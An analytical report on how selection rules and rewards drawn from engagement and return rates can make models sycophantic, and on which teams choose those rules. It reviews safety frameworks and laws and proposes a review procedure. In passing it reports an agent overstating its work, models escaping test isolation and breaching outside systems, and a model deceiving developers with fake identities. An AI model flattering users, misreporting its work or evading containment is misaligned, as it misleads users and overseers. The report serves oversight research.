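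Suppose a company tests five versions of a model, and their sycophancy and return rates are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. On average, the highest return rate among the five will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so that version's sycophancy will average 0.5 × 1.16, or 0.58, standard deviations above the mean. If the company keeps that version's training recipe and varies it again for the next update, the increase in sycophancy can build up. This can happen even if the trainers regard each version as an honest attempt at a better assistant.

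OpenAI's safety tests couldn't have prevented the release of a sycophantic model in April 2025, because its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. Any sycophantic version that did well on the existing tests would have gone on to the A/B test, where users' reactions counted in its favour.

#### Return rates as a measure of success

OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether users get done what they came to do. It also tracks how regularly people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It said it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no details.

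Return rates are a better measure than time spent, but they wouldn't have caught the problem with HH, since users were more likely to return to it. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, but it does give reason to doubt that frequent use means a product is helping.

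The product side continued to influence company goals after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, writing that OpenAI faced unprecedented competitive pressure and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Nobody has reported that this target entered a reward or a selection rule, but the head of a product had given it to the entire company, including the people who train its models.

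Such a target may affect a model's personality more when greater intelligence no longer attracts users, because staff then have to find something else that does, and a warmer or more flattering manner is an obvious candidate. Earlier upgrades had caused surges in usage, but several OpenAI employees told The Information that later improvements in the model's intelligence didn't seem to matter to most people using ChatGPT.

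### Where OpenAI places the work

OpenAI's organisation also supports the view that researchers write the rules. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* describes the company's Model Behavior team as a group of roughly 14 researchers. In August 2025, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the group would join the post-training team and report to that team's lead, Max Schwarzer. Model Behavior's founding leader, Joanne Jang, left to start a new research team within the company.

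The people who had objected to HH joined the group that trains the models. This could let them influence a reward before training, when it is easier to change, instead of commenting on a finished model. It could also make them less willing to criticise the reward, because it would be partly their own work.

In July 2026, OpenAI made a similar change to its safety teams, which began reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety. Chen promised them "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. This suggests that safety staff had previously joined these decisions late, though Chen didn't mention selection rules or rewards specifically.

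#### What the job notices describe

OpenAI's job notices are more specific about who does what. Several of them put the building of rewards in research teams:

- OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes a team that builds the data, graders and training signals for the company's agents. Its members improve reward models and the objectives used in reinforcement learning.
- OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* is for the Personality & Model Behavior team, which OpenAI lists under post-training. The work includes reward modelling and reinforcement learning.
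- OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist- Personal AGI, Model Experience* is for a team that shapes ChatGPT's default character through human data, evaluations and reward models.

Together, these notices make it unlikely that product managers write the rewards themselves, but the research jobs they describe are closely tied to the product. The agent personality team studies which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes", and works with the ChatGPT and Codex teams to use what they know about consumers to improve models. Lambert's informants in 2025 may not have been thinking about retention, but the job description for at least one OpenAI research team now includes continued use.

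The best evidence for the opposite view is an OpenAI job posting for a product manager on its core models. The product manager would build "closed learning loops" that turn product usage, feedback and other user signals into datasets, training priorities and launch decisions. They would also define success using offline tests and product metrics, and work closely with post-training researchers. The job involves all four decisions, but its duties include indexing, retrieval and ranking, so it seems to be mainly about search and may not reflect how OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's personality or trains its coding agents.

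Other notices divide the work less neatly. OpenAI expects data scientists on its Applied Product team to define "north-star metrics", the main numbers a company tries to improve, and to design A/B tests. But *Post-training*, OpenAI's notice for an evaluation scientist, assigns some of the metrics that guide ChatGPT's development to a post-training team that works alongside data scientists. OpenAI has also advertised for a product manager on Model Behavior, a research team, to set the team's priorities by balancing user needs, safety and technical innovation.

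| Decision | Evidence for product staff at OpenAI | Evidence for research staff at OpenAI | Who made it for the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success metric | Product data scientists define the main metrics | Post-training staff design metrics for ChatGPT | The product team tracked return rates |
| Selection rule | A product manager turns user signals into datasets | Post-training staff build datasets, graders and reward models | Not public |
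| Weight | A product manager turns user signals into training priorities | Post-training staff set reinforcement learning objectives | Not public |
| Release | A product manager turns user signals into launch decisions | Researchers see their projects through to launch | Not public, though good user metrics outweighed testers' concerns |

Job notices describe what a company hopes a new employee will do, often in flattering terms. Notices for a product manager and a researcher might both list taking improvements from user feedback to launch. Both could be accurate, but an outsider couldn't learn from them whose view prevails when the two disagree. OpenAI has also reorganised these teams more than once, so its later notices are weak evidence of who decided what in April 2025.

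### Evidence from Meta, Cursor and Microsoft

The published accounts from Meta and Cursor are better evidence of who makes the choice than job notices, because they describe work already done. Nie and colleagues built the reward models and sampling rules for Meta's chat characters. They could explain why one sampling method quadrupled romantic prompts, so they were almost certainly close to the decision about which sessions to use. Jackson and colleagues described how they fixed loopholes in the reward for Cursor's Composer model.

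Even so, Meta's researchers relied on product metrics. Nie and colleagues judged each version of the chat characters by its effect on engagement. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, so retention influenced the reward before anyone trained a model. A growth team's priorities could therefore have shaped the reward even if the team took no part in choosing it.

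Authorship also gives a skewed picture of who was involved. Researchers write technical papers and usually list the people who did the technical work, so a product manager who chose the engagement metric two years earlier or an executive who approved the release may not appear. Press interviews tend to have the opposite bias, since journalists more often talk to executives and product leaders. Meta may therefore look more research-led than it is, and OpenAI more product-led, because different kinds of people described each company.

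Mustafa Suleyman was responsible for both the consumer and research sides of Microsoft AI, the division that made the Copilot assistant (a different product from GitHub Copilot). In an interview with Reuters, he described focusing the team on "SSR, the rate of successful sessions". Dastin (2025) reports in *How Microsoft's AI chief measures consumer inroads for Copilot* that an AI model analyses the sentiment in anonymised logs to help determine which sessions succeeded. Suleyman said the rate had risen dramatically over four months, "and that's what we optimize for".

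This is close to what the claim describes, because a head of product chose a definition of a good session and told a large team to pursue it. The method also resembles the Qwen Team's, in which a model judged users' reactions and its judgments set training weights. But Suleyman didn't say that Microsoft used successful sessions as training examples. The team could have raised the rate by changing Copilot's interface, its instructions or the model behind it. The interview is good evidence of who defined success, but it doesn't show who wrote a rule for selecting training sessions.

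Microsoft has since separated the two roles. In March 2026, it put Jacob Andreou, previously Microsoft AI's head of product and growth, in charge of Copilot, and Suleyman moved to developing frontier models. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* links the reorganisation to Copilot's small audience. Copilot had around six million daily users in February, compared with 440 million for ChatGPT. Microsoft has not made public whether Andreou's staff, who run the product that generates the sessions, have any say in which ones it trains on.

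Anthropic, Google and xAI don't seem to have said who is responsible for choosing the sessions. Anthropic, for example, has published the conditions under which it may train on a conversation, but not which team picks the conversations.

### How far the claim holds

Product teams' influence seems clearest in the choice of success metric. At OpenAI, the product side introduced usage tracking and set a company-wide target for daily users. At Microsoft, the executive in charge of Copilot chose the rate of successful sessions. Meta's researchers used engagement measures familiar to consumer internet companies. Research teams also define some metrics, but there is little sign that they could ignore the product metrics.

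The evidence suggests that research teams choose the selection rule and its weight. Researchers at Meta wrote about these decisions in detail, and OpenAI's notices mostly assign the work of building datasets and reward models to post-training. The search-related product manager is an exception, and there may well be others. The weight is the hardest of the four to trace, because a single engineer can change it in a configuration file and few people outside the team would know.

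It is less clear who makes the release decision. HH was released because its product metrics were favourable, but neither OpenAI nor the Times names the person who approved it. Turley oversaw the update but did not necessarily make the final decision, which could have been Altman's or a committee's. Research leaders might have supported the release because they also trusted the metrics. Lambert says researchers and engineers strongly tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, so a launch committee made up entirely of researchers might have released HH too.

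The claim is weakest about growth teams. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write about a product team, and OpenAI's notices are for product managers and data scientists. Apart from Andreou's promotion, almost nothing connects a team with "growth" in its name to these decisions. Growth staff might be involved through the experiments they run or the metrics they maintain, but nobody outside the companies can currently tell.

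A more defensible claim is that researchers usually write the selection rules, while product metrics often determine which rules look successful and which models the company releases. This is harder to fix by reorganising than a growth team secretly writing the reward would be. Suppose the thumbs-up reward had come from a growth team and OpenAI had responded by giving all such rewards to post-training. The researchers would still have tested new versions on users, and a version like HH would still have had the best return rate. Whoever reviews a selection rule therefore also needs to see the metric the company will use to judge it.

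It is also unclear who proposed the thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o case, who set its weight, and who had to approve it, though OpenAI could find out from its own records. If one person proposed the reward and set its weight, and nobody else had to approve it, the company had no review of that decision to strengthen. If several teams approved it after looking only at test results, each may have assumed that another team had checked what the reward would teach.

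## What existing safety reviews examine

OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o all examined already trained models. Company safety reviews still mostly test a trained model and the safeguards around it, and published descriptions of these reviews rarely mention the rewards or selection rules that shaped the model.

### OpenAI's promise after the sycophantic update

In spring 2025, only some of OpenAI's pre-launch checks could stop a launch. OpenAI writes that these blocking safety evaluations mostly dealt with direct harm by malicious users. It also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide, and whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) too, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI might therefore have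 launched a model that deceived ordinary users more often than its predecessor.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy, as four former US government technologists point out in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). But the launch process included no test of whether the model complied.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch, and would block a launch based on testers' impressions even if the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review process and planned early trials with volunteers for some models.

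Under this policy, the testers' doubts about HH could have been enough to stop its launch. But the policy concerned launches, and OpenAI did not commit to reviewing new rewards before training on them, even though it had identified one as a likely contributor to the problem. Nor did it say who would approve a model's behaviour. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed who had authorised the April update as an open question. It also noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

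### Frameworks for severe harm

OpenAI has a more formal process for the most dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

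The committee can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's nonprofit. On many other occasions, it had asked for information or more data before its final review.

These reviewers would examine a selection rule only if it affected a severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

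OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation centres on strategic attempts to distort people's behaviour, such as influence operations and election interference. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned a thumbs-up would probably fall outside it, even though this category sounds closest to sycophancy. OpenAI also calls its approach to this risk exploratory, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

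The framework does recognise that further training can change a model's risks. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example in the framework is a model whose capabilities "materially change through further post-training".

This trigger could easily miss a change in habits. The coding agent in the earlier example went from overstating its work in 30% of sessions to 43%, but it could already write a false report before the change, so a test of its abilities might give the same result before and after. OpenAI also allows for lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed, and these would be more likely to detect the change. But the framework says only that OpenAI "may" run them, and it doesn't mention changes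 to rewards or data selection as a trigger.

Other developers' policies have much in common with OpenAI's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, schedules for evaluations, and internal and external oversight, but not approval of rewards or selection rules. METR stresses that each policy is different, so an individual company could still require such approval in its policy or in an internal procedure.

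### Review before each stage

OpenAI changed its process substantially in 2026. In July, one of its research models got around the controls meant to isolate it during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now considers its original Preparedness Framework, mostly written in 2023, out of date for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. It is harder to say who does the underlying assessments, because OpenAI disputes a report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

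OpenAI showed that it could stop training as well as releases. It paused some training for two weeks, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter security and safety requirements for the training environment. It restarted a large run on August 28.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework for them. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The proposal is the closest OpenAI has come to a general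 requirement for review before training, when a selection rule would be easiest to change.

On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a three-stage process in which researchers train and test a model in isolation, staff then use it for ordinary work, and finally it is released to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and that the review assesses both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

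The move to staff use matters because it gives a model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. It also replays records of its staff's work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave. Realistic sessions like these could reveal whether an agent overstates its work. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and reviews any warnings from the period of staff use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models.

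During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. On September 20, an agent practising a search task found a gap in the isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

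These controls check whether a model is escaping or misbehaving. In principle, the same monitoring could reveal an agent becoming less honest during training, since OpenAI monitors all its frontier models' output at this stage. Someone would still have to look for the change and trace it to a reward or a selection rule. According to 日本時事新聞, the reviews cover models and safeguards but include no separate approval of how the company chose its training examples.

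| Review | What triggers it | Who reviews | What they examine | Who can block | Are reward or data-selection changes named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch review, as revised in May 2025 | Each launch | Expert testers and evaluation staff | The finished model's safety, behaviour and usefulness | Not public | No |
| *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) | Dangerous capabilities | Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership; the board committee can halt a release | No |
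| *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, May 2026) | Deployment of a covered model; sometimes an update | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Severe risks and safeguards | As under the *Preparedness Framework* | No, though further post-training can prompt a new report |
| Three-stage review (OpenAI, November 2026) | A move to staff use or public release | Safety reviewers; the Safety Advisory Group may check | The model and its safeguards | Not public; the board committee oversees | Not in 日本時事新聞's account |
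| Elements common to several developers' policies (METR) | Set times before, during or after development | Internal and external overseers | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | Varies by company | Not a common element |

Meta's checks on its chat characters likewise leave out the sampling rules.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

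This is good evidence that the 2025 promise had some effect. Shortly before its annual developer conference, OpenAI gave up a planned release because of the kind of behaviour that its earlier deception tests had mostly just tracked. The overstating agent in the worked example also learned to report inaccurately, so a release review can catch the kind of fault that a careless selection rule produces.

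The decision to scrap Astra 6.1 doesn't show that a selection rule caused the fault. OpenAI hasn't published a cause, and other rewards or the simulated tasks used in training could be responsible. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the failings. That suggests it expected to correct them in post-training, where selection rules for user sessions have most of their effect. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November but hasn't said whether it changed any selection rule after Astra 6.1.

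OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models had to pass before staff could use them, and it later released GPT-6 Astra to the public. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute then found that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute still found the behaviour concerning.

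### What a release test leaves for the next round

Testing the finished model can catch problems that inspecting each selection rule may miss, because the finished model reflects all of its training, including combinations that nobody considered. In the earlier example, two rewards each looked harmless alone, but a good honesty test on the combined model would have caught the problem. A reviewer reading a selection rule may also not know how users will respond to it. A company that could keep only one kind of review would probably do better to keep the release tests.

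However, those tests can find only what they measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks and saw new failures that its existing evaluations had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has gaps. With fixed tests, for example, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

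Small changes are hard to detect even with the right test. Suppose 70% of an agent's reports are honest and 30% are overstated, and a selection rule keeps 50% of the sessions with honest reports and 55% of those with overstated ones. If the new model reproduces the mix in the kept sessions exactly, each round multiplies the ratio of overstated to honest reports by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.50).

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
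|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated reports, % | 30.0 | 32.0 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 50.3 |

Suppose a release review compares each version with the one before and blocks any increase of more than five percentage points in how often the agent overstates its work. Every version would pass, because the largest single increase is 2.4 points, yet after nine rounds the agent would overstate its work more than half the time. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much without a large test. If each version attempted a separate set of 1,000 tasks, an increase of two points could easily arise by chance.

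A fixed ceiling of 40% would do better, stopping the fifth update. But by then the company would have four rounds of sessions from models that the rule had already shaped, and reusing those sessions would pass some of the problem on to later models. A comparison of keep rates could have exposed the bias before the first round of training. The gap between 50% and 55% is small, but a company with hundreds of thousands of sessions could measure it precisely if it had a reliable way to tell which reports were overstated.

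Blocking a model's release also leaves the rule that selected its training sessions in place unless someone changes it. Suppose engineers in the earlier example used extra training to restore the original mix of behaviours, then applied the same rule to new sessions. The next model would again overstate 43% of its reports. The release review would have to catch the same fault each time, and might miss it if the extra training taught the model to behave well on the test without changing how it behaves with users.

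Frequent updates make models harder to review. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether the safety report for its most capable models needs updating. A company that retrained every five hours, Cursor's fastest pace, could release more than 800 versions in that time. Automated tests can keep up with that schedule. A committee can't review each version, but it could review the rule for selecting training sessions, which may stay the same for hundreds of versions.

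### What the law requires

Three legal texts deal with parts of this problem. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2, 2025, developers that put new ones on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation and provide it to regulators on request. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to do the same for models that were already on the market. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must describe the main design choices in training, the reasons for them, what the model "is designed to optimise for", and how the developer obtained, selected and filtered the data.

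A selection rule for user sessions fits this description well, because it is a method of selecting data and partly determines what the model is optimised for. It is less clear how much detail a regulator would expect. A company might write that it selects high-quality conversations using user feedback, which would be true of almost every method described so far. It might leave out the useful details, such as which reactions count and how much weight they get. The Act also doesn't require the documentation to identify who approved the rule, and the public has no general right to see the documentation.

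The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about who is responsible for risk. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined when it came out in July 2025. Under the safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories commit to assigning clear responsibility for systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from those models, at every level of the organisation. The code separates responsibility for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that this management is adequate. It gives a head of research and a head of product as examples of risk owners.

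That last role comes close to making someone responsible for a selection rule. If a company's rule made a model much more likely to evade human control, the executive who owned that risk would be responsible for managing it. But the executive's responsibility is for that risk, so it doesn't obviously extend to a rule that makes a chatbot more flattering or a coding agent less frank about its tests. The code also doesn't require that executive to approve each rule.

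OpenAI publicly describes its own arrangements in fairly general terms. Its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the code, and that subsidiary's board is responsible for overseeing systemic risk. Its US operating company is responsible for complying with California's law. Several senior officials, including the head of safety systems and the general counsel, may propose changes to the framework, and OpenAI publishes material changes within 30 days. These rules show who may change the framework, but they provide no equivalent record for changes to the training data.

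California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This could help someone who believed that a reward was producing a model likely to cause mass harm, but it would be less useful to a tester who thought only that a model had become too flattering.

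None of the three requires a named person to approve a selection rule. A European regulator could ask a developer how it selected its data. If the developer had signed the code, the regulator could also ask who was responsible for its systemic risks. The developer could answer both questions fully even if one engineer had chosen the rule and nobody else had reviewed it.

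## How a review of selection rules could work

No company or regulator appears to have published a full procedure for approving a selection rule. But the parts of one exist in a documentation format for AI systems that keep learning, a way of dividing responsibility for risk, and the checks that banks make on their statistical models. Each needs adapting because it was designed for other problems.

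### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document that records what an AI system optimises for and how that changes over time. (Lambert is the newsletter writer who blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy on a simple training error.) Older formats, such as model cards, describe a model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues thought that even a series of these documents wouldn't be enough for a product that keeps learning from its users, because the documents leave out why the designers chose an objective and what evidence would change their minds.

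A Reward Report has six sections, covering basic details, the goal, the people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and plans for maintenance. Designers must state whether they reweight, filter or discard data. They must also list known cases of reward hacking, decide which events will trigger a new review, and keep a log of changes.

The most useful idea for selection rules is to separate performance metrics from oversight metrics. Performance metrics include anything the designers use to tune the system, even if it isn't in the reward. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to list return rates for its April 2025 update, because it used them to help choose a version. Oversight metrics are ones the designers watch but don't train on, and the designers must explain why each is left out of the reward. A good reason is that a model can learn to exploit any measure it is trained on,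 which makes the measure useless as a check.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, which Meta designed to improve through users' feedback. Meta's team helped, but the resulting document lacks answers that a reviewer of selection rules would most want. The part on how Meta measured the reward is blank. Gilbert and colleagues couldn't say how often Meta would retrain the bot or how it would weigh users' feedback against paid annotators' labels. Meta used a selection rule, a classifier that kept hostile users' feedback out of the training data, but Gilbert and colleagues could only ask how Meta would update it.

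A form like this is more useful if the people who wrote the rule complete it before training. Someone also needs the authority to act on it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), by mostly the same researchers, describes certification of deployed systems as the long-term goal, but the format doesn't make anyone responsible for approving a reward.

### Three lines of defence

Many large companies assign responsibility for managing and checking risks through a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI developers. The first line is the managers who build the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the risk, legal and compliance specialists who support and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

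The research lead whose team wrote a selection rule would be responsible for what the model learns from the sessions it selects. Someone else would challenge the rule, and auditors would later check that the challenge took place. Schuett advises against splitting responsibility among several executives because doing so dilutes it.

There is little good evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say second-line staff are often too close to the people making money, lack the skills to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. Extra layers can also create false confidence and, as Davies and Zhivitskaya argue in a passage Schuett quotes, leave no one really in charge.

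Schuett also thinks companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, who rarely see risk management as their job. That advice is hard to apply to selection rules, because a lawyer or a conventional risk manager would struggle to notice that discarding broken tool calls can reward an agent for breaking them. The second line would need to recruit people who have trained models, and most of them work for the teams they would review.

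### How banks check their models

Banks use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan. From 2011, the main US guidance on checking these models was a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, on which banks and their suppliers relied heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it on April 17, 2026.

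The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge" by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. OpenAI's testers had the expertise to see that something was wrong with HH, a version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew, but they apparently lacked the standing to stop its release.

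Validators examine a model's main design choices, including data selection, generally before the bank first uses the model. If the need is urgent, the bank may start earlier, with limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. Under the guidance, the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers sit in the organisation, though conflicting incentives between developers and validators are also a concern.

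The guidance is not binding on banks or AI developers, and it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the regulators planned to ask for public comment, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

In November, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that does cover these systems, which it calls by the US government's new term, "super intelligence". It bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure instead of how advanced the system is, so a simple agent that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other suggestions, including approval at important stages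 and validation adapted to continuously updated models. This framework isn't binding either, and it deals with how banks use AI, not with how developers train it.

Banking is also an easier case in one respect, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid and can compare a model's predictions with what happened. An AI company may never learn that a flattering answer led someone to make a bad decision.

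### An eight-step procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis. None of these sources proposes it as a whole, and no company has said that it uses it.

| Step | What happens | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement | The proposer writes down the rule, its purpose and the bad behaviour it might reward | Reward Reports |
| 2. Owner | One named manager answers for the rule | Schuett; bank guidance |
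| 3. Sorting | The company decides how much review the change needs | The OCC's focus on consequences; the comparison of keep rates is new |
| 4. Matched run | Researchers train models that differ only in the rule | Han and colleagues' experiment; making it a condition of approval is new |
| 5. Tests | Evaluators compare the models' behaviour | New as a set, adapted from published experiments |
| 6. Sign-off | Someone outside the team whose metric benefits approves or refuses | "Effective challenge" in banking; the criterion of whose metric benefits is new |
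| 7. Monitoring | Automatic checks compare the live system with the approved limits | Reward Reports; bank guidance |
| 8. Audit | Internal auditors compare the approval with what actually ran | Schuett; bank guidance |

The third step keeps the procedure practical, since most changes to a training pipeline are minor. But a company can't tell from a description whether a change is minor, because removing invalid tool calls sounds like routine cleaning. It could instead label a sample of sessions by behaviour and calculate how the change would affect each behaviour's share of the training data. A full review might be necessary if any share would rise or fall by more than 5% of its current value, or if the change introduces a new success label. The 5% limit would have triggered a review even of the rule that slowly made overstated reports more common, because its first round raised their share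 from 30% to 32%, an increase of about 7%.

Changes below the limit would need only the owner's approval and an entry in the log.

### Counting a next-day return as success

An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A company chooses training examples for its chat assistant using a judge model, which scores each session from 0 to 1 for helpfulness. A post-training researcher proposes a new score:

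score = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × return

Here, return is 1 if the user came back the next day and 0 otherwise. The company would keep sessions that score above a fixed threshold. The product team likes the idea because the team has a target for daily users. Han and colleagues mention next-day return as a possible user signal, so the proposal is realistic.

#### The form and its owner

The researcher and the owner complete a form adapted from the Reward Report. The lines about who benefits and the permitted range are additions.

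| Item | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rule | The formula above, applied to personal accounts whose users allow training |
| Purpose | To favour answers that people find worth returning for |
| Owner | The research lead for the assistant's post-training |
| Who benefits | The product team, through its target for daily users |
| Bad behaviour that could score well | Unfinished answers, flattery, encouraging attachment, discouraging other sources of help |
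| What the rule can't detect | Whether someone returned because the first answer was wrong, or stayed away because it solved the problem |
| Measures to watch but not train on | The behaviour tests, and the mix of answers in the kept sessions |
| Permitted range | To be set at sign-off |
| Next review | After 90 days, or after any product change that affects how often people return |

Filling in the review form exposes a weakness in selecting sessions by whether the user returns the next day. This rule can miss good answers, because a person whose question about a tax form was fully answered has no reason to come back.

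Whether a user returns after a session also depends heavily on the user. Suppose daily users produce half of all sessions and return after 90% of them, while everyone else returns after 20%. If the company kept only sessions followed by a return, daily users' share would rise from 50% to 82% (0.45 ÷ 0.55), regardless of answer quality. The assistant would then learn mostly from its heaviest users, the group with the worst average outcomes in OpenAI's study with MIT. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, can be much harder to model than hearts.

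#### Sorting the change

To separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the users, the company looks only at sessions in which people who don't use the assistant daily asked for personal advice. A model labels 50,000 such sessions by how the answer ends, and people check a sample of the labels. The current rule keeps about the same share of sessions for each of the three kinds of ending.

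| How the answer ends | Share of sessions | Keep rate under the proposal | Share of kept sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answers fully and stops | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| It leaves something for the next day | 20% | 45% | 30% |
| It refers the user to a friend or professional | 20% | 15% | 10% |

The proposal would increase by half the share of answers that hold something back, and halve the share that send people elsewhere for help. Both changes are far above 5%, so the proposal gets a full review. It would get one anyway because next-day return is a new success label.

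#### The matched run

After seeing these figures, the owner adds a milder version of the rule. It gives returns a weight of 10% instead of 30%, and ignores them in conversations about health, relationships or emotional problems.

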